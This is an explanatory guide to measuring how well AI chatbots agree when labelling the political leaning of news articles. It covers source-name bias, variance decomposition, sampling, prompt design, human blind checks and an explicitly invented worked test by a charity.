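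The label drove the models' ratings apart because it lowered some more than others. DeepSeek's average on international politics fell almost 22 points more than o3-mini's, although both had read the same words. An outlet's name could create differences between models in the same way in a test of political labels.

Haroon and colleagues show that outlet names change political labels. GPT-4o labelled a headline about Trump's standing "neutral" when no source was given and "liberal" when CNN was named as the source. Naming Newsmax, a conservative channel, as the source changed its label for "Democrats introduce bill to block Trump from holding office" from "liberal" to "conservative".

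Naming the outlet also made the models look more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy on AllSides articles rose from 50 to 87 percent when it was given the outlet's name and 12 examples. But a simple neural network given only the outlet's name matched AllSides' ratings on 69 percent of the articles. Much of GPT-4o's improvement may therefore come from linking the outlet's name to its rating rather than from better analysis of the article.

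Models probably agree more when they see a familiar outlet name, and may agree less when only one of them recognises it. In both cases, agreement would be a poorer measure of how the models read the article itself, which is the main reason to remove outlet and author names before testing.

Removing visible signs of the source may not stop a model from identifying it. When Wang and colleagues asked their model to explain its political labels, its explanations drew on background knowledge from training as well as on the article. A model may recognise a columnist's style or a famous investigation without seeing a name.

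Comparing labels assigned with and without a source's name shows how much the name affects them. *Fair and Balanced?*, a 2016 study by Budak, Goel and Rao, made this comparison with people. According to *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026), two people coded each of more than 10,000 political articles, and only one of them could see the outlet's name. A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, published by the German science news service idw, recommends the same check for chatbots.

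### Splitting the variance

To compare these causes, a researcher can have several models score the same articles under several prompts, with every model scoring every article under every prompt. Each score is then a sum of parts:

score = overall average + article + model + article-by-model + article-by-prompt + residual

The variance of each part shows how much it contributes to the differences between scores. In this invented case, the variances add up to 100:

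| Part | What it describes | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Some articles score further right than others with every model and prompt | 60 |
| Model | One model scores all articles further right than another does | 10 |
| Article-by-model | A model scores particular articles unusually far left or right | 15 |
| Article-by-prompt | A prompt moves particular articles left or right for all models | 5 |
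| Residual | Random variation between runs, and anything else | 10 |

A complete analysis would also include one part for prompts that shift every article's score equally and another for prompts that shift all of a single model's scores. The example assumes both are zero.

Statistical software estimates the parts from averages. The variance of the articles' average scores is larger than the article part, because each average also includes some variation from the other parts. With four models, five prompts and one run of each combination, that variance would be 60 + 15/4 + 5/5 + 10/20, or 65.25, so the software subtracts the extra 5.25.

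The variances show how much of the disagreement the test itself produces. Suppose two models score the same article under different prompts. The article part is the same for both, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Each remaining part counts once for each model, so the expected squared difference is 2 × (10 + 15 + 5 + 10), or 80. Random variation contributes 20 and the different prompts contribute 10, together 38 percent of the disagreement. The models' overall shift contributes another 20, which rescaling could remove. The remaining 30 comes from the models' different judgements of particular articles.

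When both models get the same prompt, the article-by-prompt part also cancels, and the expected squared difference falls to 70. The models agree better partly because the prompt has shifted the ratings of the same articles in the same direction for both. Another prompt might put the articles in a different order.

The same variances show how consistently a single model orders articles. As in the intraclass correlation for consistency, the model part drops out:

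consistency in ordering = 60 / (60 + 15 + 5 + 10) = 60 / 90 = 0.67

Including the model part gives an absolute consistency of 60 / 100, or 0.60.

Averaging reduces only the parts that vary between the scores being averaged. Averaging scores from four models that share one prompt reduces the article-by-model part from 15 to 3.75 and the residual from 10 to 2.5, but the article-by-prompt part stays at 5. The total is then 71.25, so consistency in ordering is 60 / 71.25, or 0.84. The next table compares this with other ways of using four scores, assuming that the whole residual is random variation between runs.

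| Scores used for each article | Total variance | Consistency in ordering |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, one run | 90 | 0.67 |
| One model, one prompt, four runs | 82.5 | 0.73 |
| One model, four prompts | 78.75 | 0.76 |
| Four models, one shared prompt | 71.25 | 0.84 |
| Four models, each with a different prompt | 67.5 | 0.89 |

Asking the same chatbot four times helps least here, because every run shares the quirks of the same model and prompt. Repeat runs would help more if the model's answers varied from run to run as much as the residual variance in some studies might suggest. How the options rank therefore depends on the variances, which a researcher has to estimate for the specific models and articles.

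The article part of 60 also includes any error that all the models make under every prompt, so even a consistency of 0.89 would not show that the order is correct.

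## How to run a test and read its result

Anyone who can send articles to several chatbots can measure how well they agree. The order of the steps matters, because a tester who has already seen the chatbots' labels can usually find a prompt, a statistic or a set of articles that makes the result look better.

1. Write down what the labels are for and how good they need to be.
2. Collect political articles from many outlets, topics and countries, including some published after the models' training data ends.
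3. Remove the names of outlets and authors.
4. Fix the categories, definitions, prompts and statistics.
5. Choose models from different developers and record their versions and the dates.
6. Run every article through each model several times, then again with a second prompt.
7. Have several people label some of the articles without seeing the outlet or the models' answers.
8. Publish the labels for every article.

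### Deciding what counts as good enough

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to set a target for agreement before they start, based on how the labels will be used. A school that prints a label above each article might decide that nine in ten labels must be right. A researcher who wants to know whether a newspaper moved right after an election can accept more errors, as long as the errors stay the same over time.

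Later decisions can change the findings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) cites research that replicated 37 labelling tasks and found that about 31 percent of hypothesis tests led to incorrect conclusions, depending on the set-up.

### Drawing the articles

No single outlet or event should dominate the sample, so the tester might take at most ten articles from each outlet and one about each event. People should check that the articles are political, since models also disagree about which ones are. Each country needs enough articles, and a sample of 400 split evenly among four countries has only 100 from each.

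Models may have seen older articles, and commentary on them, during training. If about half the articles were published after every model's training data ends, the tester can compare agreement on the older and newer halves, as Dutta and colleagues did with their television segments. With 200 articles in each half and agreement near 0.80, a difference smaller than about 0.08 could be due to chance.

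Outlet names also appear inside articles, in phrases such as "told the *Guardian*", so deleting the byline and web address is not enough.

### Balanced samples and ordinary news

A sample with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles gives different agreement figures from a sample of ordinary news, even if the models behave identically in both. Suppose two models label articles at these rates:

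| Kind of article | Both give the right label | Both wrongly say "centre" | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Centre | 85% | 0% | 15% |

Suppose also that in every disagreement one model says "centre", and that each model does so equally often. The results then depend on the mixture:

| Sample | Left, centre, right | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
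| Ordinary news | 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Raw agreement is higher for ordinary news because these models agree more often about centre articles. Kappa is lower because one label dominates.

A balanced sample is better for comparing models or testing whether they recognise left and right articles at all. In this example, 400 ordinary articles would include only 40 from the left. A sample of ordinary news is better for estimating how often readers will get conflicting labels.

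A balanced sample can provide both figures if the tester records each article's chance of selection and gives more weight to the kinds that the sample under-represents. Dutta and colleagues used such weights when they checked which rhetorical features were associated with partisan scores. In the example, weighting the results to match the mix of ordinary news raises the figure from 0.75 to 0.82. The weighted figure is less precise because a third of the articles carry 80 percent of the weight. With 400 articles, its margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 4 for a sample of ordinary news.

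### How many articles and queries

For raw agreement p on n articles, the 95 percent margin is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At an agreement of 0.80, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 articles, 4 with 400 and 2 with 1,600. Halving the margin takes four times as many articles.

Testing four models on 400 articles, with two prompts and three runs of each prompt, takes 9,600 queries. Reducing the number of runs is the best way to lower that total. Kishore simulated ratings of language learners' written requests, with three models, four prompts and five runs. One query per text gave a reliability of 0.74. Five runs of the same model and prompt raised it only to 0.78, while four queries spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Repeat runs agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, so a researcher who checked only that agreement would have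 thought the ratings were excellent.

Some repeat runs are still needed to separate noise from disagreement between models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend treating each run as one draw from a distribution and reporting the centre and spread. They also warn that a stable overall score can hide changes in which texts a model gets wrong. A tester could run 100 of the articles three times and the rest once, cutting the total from 9,600 queries to 4,800.

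Someone without programming skills could paste 30 articles into each of two chatbots twice, starting a new conversation every time, for a total of 120 queries. At an agreement of 0.80, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so this version can detect only large differences.

### Fixing the prompts and choosing the models

A small pilot with separate articles can show whether the models understand the task. Fang and colleagues asked a model to rate the specificity of students' study goals, and its agreement with experts on ten conversations was low, with an alpha of 0.222. The model's explanations showed that it was also judging whether the goals were measurable. After the researchers revised the prompt, alpha reached 0.894.

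Revising a prompt repeatedly on the same texts favours wording that happens to suit those texts. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend using 10 to 20 percent of the human-labelled texts to develop prompts, 40 to 60 percent to choose between them and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for a single final evaluation. A tester should also avoid choosing the prompt that makes the chatbots agree most, since a prompt that led them to label every article "centre" would produce the highest agreement.

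The second prompt should keep the definitions and change only the wording, the order of the options or the format. Kishore treats a version that adds a criterion as a different instrument, and suggests having two experts confirm that the prompts are equivalent. Larger changes can reverse the direction of a model's errors. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, describes a case in which a model found appeals to authority in comments 96 percent more often than people did. After researchers added worked examples to the prompt, it found them 38 percent less often than people did.

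Choosing models from different developers reduces the risk of testing near-copies but doesn't eliminate it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. At least one model should have openly available weights, so that anyone can save it and repeat the test after the companies retire the others.

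*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration researchers, asks them to report each model's name, version, settings and date of use. Many researchers omit such details. Of the 50 tasks Desai and colleagues examined, only 6 came with an explanation of how researchers turned the model's written answer into a label. Some researchers discarded refusals and others repeated the question until the model answered, so a tester should choose a rule for handling refusals in advance and report how often it applied.

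### Having people read some of the articles

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts for deciding whether a model can replace a person. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the test in which different people can label different texts, and found that about 100 texts are often enough. They take three human labels for each text, replace one at random with the model's label and recalculate agreement, repeating this on many resampled sets of texts. By default, a model passes only if the results support the conclusion that it increases disagreement by less than 10 percent.

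Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35 percent of the combinations. The figure rose to 47 percent when each model used its best prompt for each dataset. They recommend the test only when agreement among the people is at least 0.2, because below that level the people agree too little for a model to preserve their shared judgement.

For political articles, the raters should include people from the left, centre and right, and each should finish rating before hearing anyone else's view. The tester should choose the subset at random, because people who read only the articles on which chatbots disagree will miss every error the chatbots share. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37 percent of the claims two models both accepted were false, even after the researchers allowed for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

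A model can pass such a test because it makes the same mistakes as people. Pita describes research in which ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and judged how attracted the daters were. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Pita attributes this to people and the model both taking negative words as a sign of rejection, when in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. News articles have no such outcome to check ratings against, so a shared mistake could go unnoticed.

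### Publishing the labels

Most studies publish totals, but a file with one row per query would let anyone calculate any statistic. Each row needs the article's title and date, the model and version, the date of the query, the prompt, the run, the full answer and the label taken from it. The human labels belong in the same file. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces the GUIDE-LLM checklist, a standard form for behavioural scientists to report how they used models.

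Fang and colleagues advise waiting until the experiment is over to publish the labels, because models may train on anything already public. Later models may still train on the published labels, so the tester might withhold 100 articles. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping such an audit set, which researchers label again whenever a model's version changes.

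### An invented test

This test and its results are invented. A charity makes reading packs for schools, with about equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, and wants to print a label above each article giving its political orientation. It plans to print only labels on which four models agree, and decides in advance that at least 90 percent of those must be right.

The charity draws a balanced sample of 400 articles because of how it assembles its packs. Models A, B, C and D score each article from 0 (left) to 100 (right), three times with each of two prompts. Scores below 40 count as left and scores above 60 as right. To compare models, the charity averages each model's six scores for an article.

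| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, two runs | 0.95 raw agreement |
| Same model, two prompts | 0.90 raw agreement |
| A, B and C with one another | 0.84 raw agreement |
| D with the other three | 0.58 raw agreement |
| Lowest rank correlation between two models | 0.94 |
| The same, for centrist outlets only | 0.78 |

Noise cannot explain D's low agreement with the other models, because all four give nearly the same scores when they rate an article again. D calls 72 percent of the articles "centre", compared with about 35 percent for the others, but all four put the articles in much the same order. The charity uses 200 of the articles to estimate the shift and stretch in D's scores, then corrects D's scores for the other 200. On those 200, the correction raises D's agreement with the other models from 0.58 to 0.82, so most of the gap was a difference in calibration.

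A panel of five people then reads 100 of the second 200 articles. The four models agree on 66 of these, and the panel's majority gives the same label to 51 of the 66. The charity mixes the 15 disputed articles with 15 of the 51 and gives all 30 to three new readers, who know neither the outlets nor the earlier labels. The new readers confirm the labels of all 15 undisputed articles. On the 15 disputed ones, they side with the panel on 9 and with the models on 4, and they can't agree on 2.

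The models' shared labels were therefore right for 55 to 57 of the 66 articles, or 83 to 86 percent. That is below the target, so the charity does not print the labels. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the true figure could still be 90 percent, but the charity does not have the evidence it wanted that the labels were good enough.

Most of the errors were on articles that all four models labelled "centre", where they were correct on at most 17 of 24. When all four chose "left" or all four chose "right", they were correct on 40 of 42. The charity could print only the "left" and "right" labels, but it had this idea after seeing the results and should test it on new articles first. If 95 percent of those labels were correct again, the charity would need about 75 of them for the lower end of the margin of error to reach 90 percent.

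### Matching the result to a cause

The patterns below are easiest to check from the top down, because noise lowers every other kind of agreement too.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Low repeat agreement | Noise | Average more runs, and check whether the unstable articles are unclear to people too |
| High repeat agreement, but labels change with the prompt | Sensitivity to wording | Make the definitions more precise, or average over prompts |
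| High repeat agreement, similar order, different labels | Calibration difference | Estimate the correction on half the articles and try it on the other half |
| High repeat agreement, different order | Different concepts of left and right | Compare the order within each topic, and separate economic from social questions |
| High inter-model agreement, low agreement with the reference labels | Shared error or a poor reference | Have new readers label the disputed articles blind |
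| High agreement with both | Sound labels, or an error that people and models share | Look for irrelevant features that raise or lower the scores |

Kennedy and colleagues' results for the commercial models other than DeepSeek fit the fifth pattern. In blind adjudication, the new readers need the same definitions as the models and some undisputed articles mixed in, so that they can't guess which labels are in doubt. If the readers agree with the reference labels, the models share an error. If they agree with the models, the reference labels are poor. If they divide evenly, the article may not have one correct label.

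Kishore's simulation includes an example of the last pattern. The models' combined scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score, and by the usual measures they matched the human raters at least as well as those raters matched one another. But Kishore had built in a bias towards long answers, which appeared only in a separate check of whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grew with length. For political articles, the same check could use the article's tone or the number of times it names a party leader instead of length.

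### What each view predicts

If chatbots contradict one another too much to be trusted, they should still rank articles in different orders after the tester averages several runs and prompts, and rescaling their scores should help little. Low agreement between repeated runs of the same chatbot would also support this view, because a reader who asks once gets an unreliable answer whatever the cause. High agreement between repeated runs, similar rankings across chatbots, and a large improvement on new articles after rescaling would each count against it.

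If chatbots rank articles in a similar order but use the scale differently, each chatbot should give similar ratings when the test is repeated, rank correlations between chatbots should be high, and their labels should match much better after rescaling. These results are too easy to get with a balanced sample, so a harder test is to check whether the rank correlations stay high among ordinary reports. Correlations close to zero there would count against this hypothesis, as would a correction that was estimated on one half of the articles and failed on the other.

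If agreement is weak evidence of correctness, blinded readers should reject many of the labels that the models share. Among articles with the same reference label, the models should also be wrong about the same articles more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The view would be doubtful if readers from across the political spectrum confirmed nearly all the shared labels, or if the models' errors overlapped no more than expected by chance.

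The second and third views can both be right, because models that order articles similarly may be making the same mistakes. In the invented test, the order of the articles and the fact that rescaling worked are evidence against the first view and for the second, though less strongly for centrist outlets. The third view holds for the shared "centre" labels, but not for the "left" and "right" ones.
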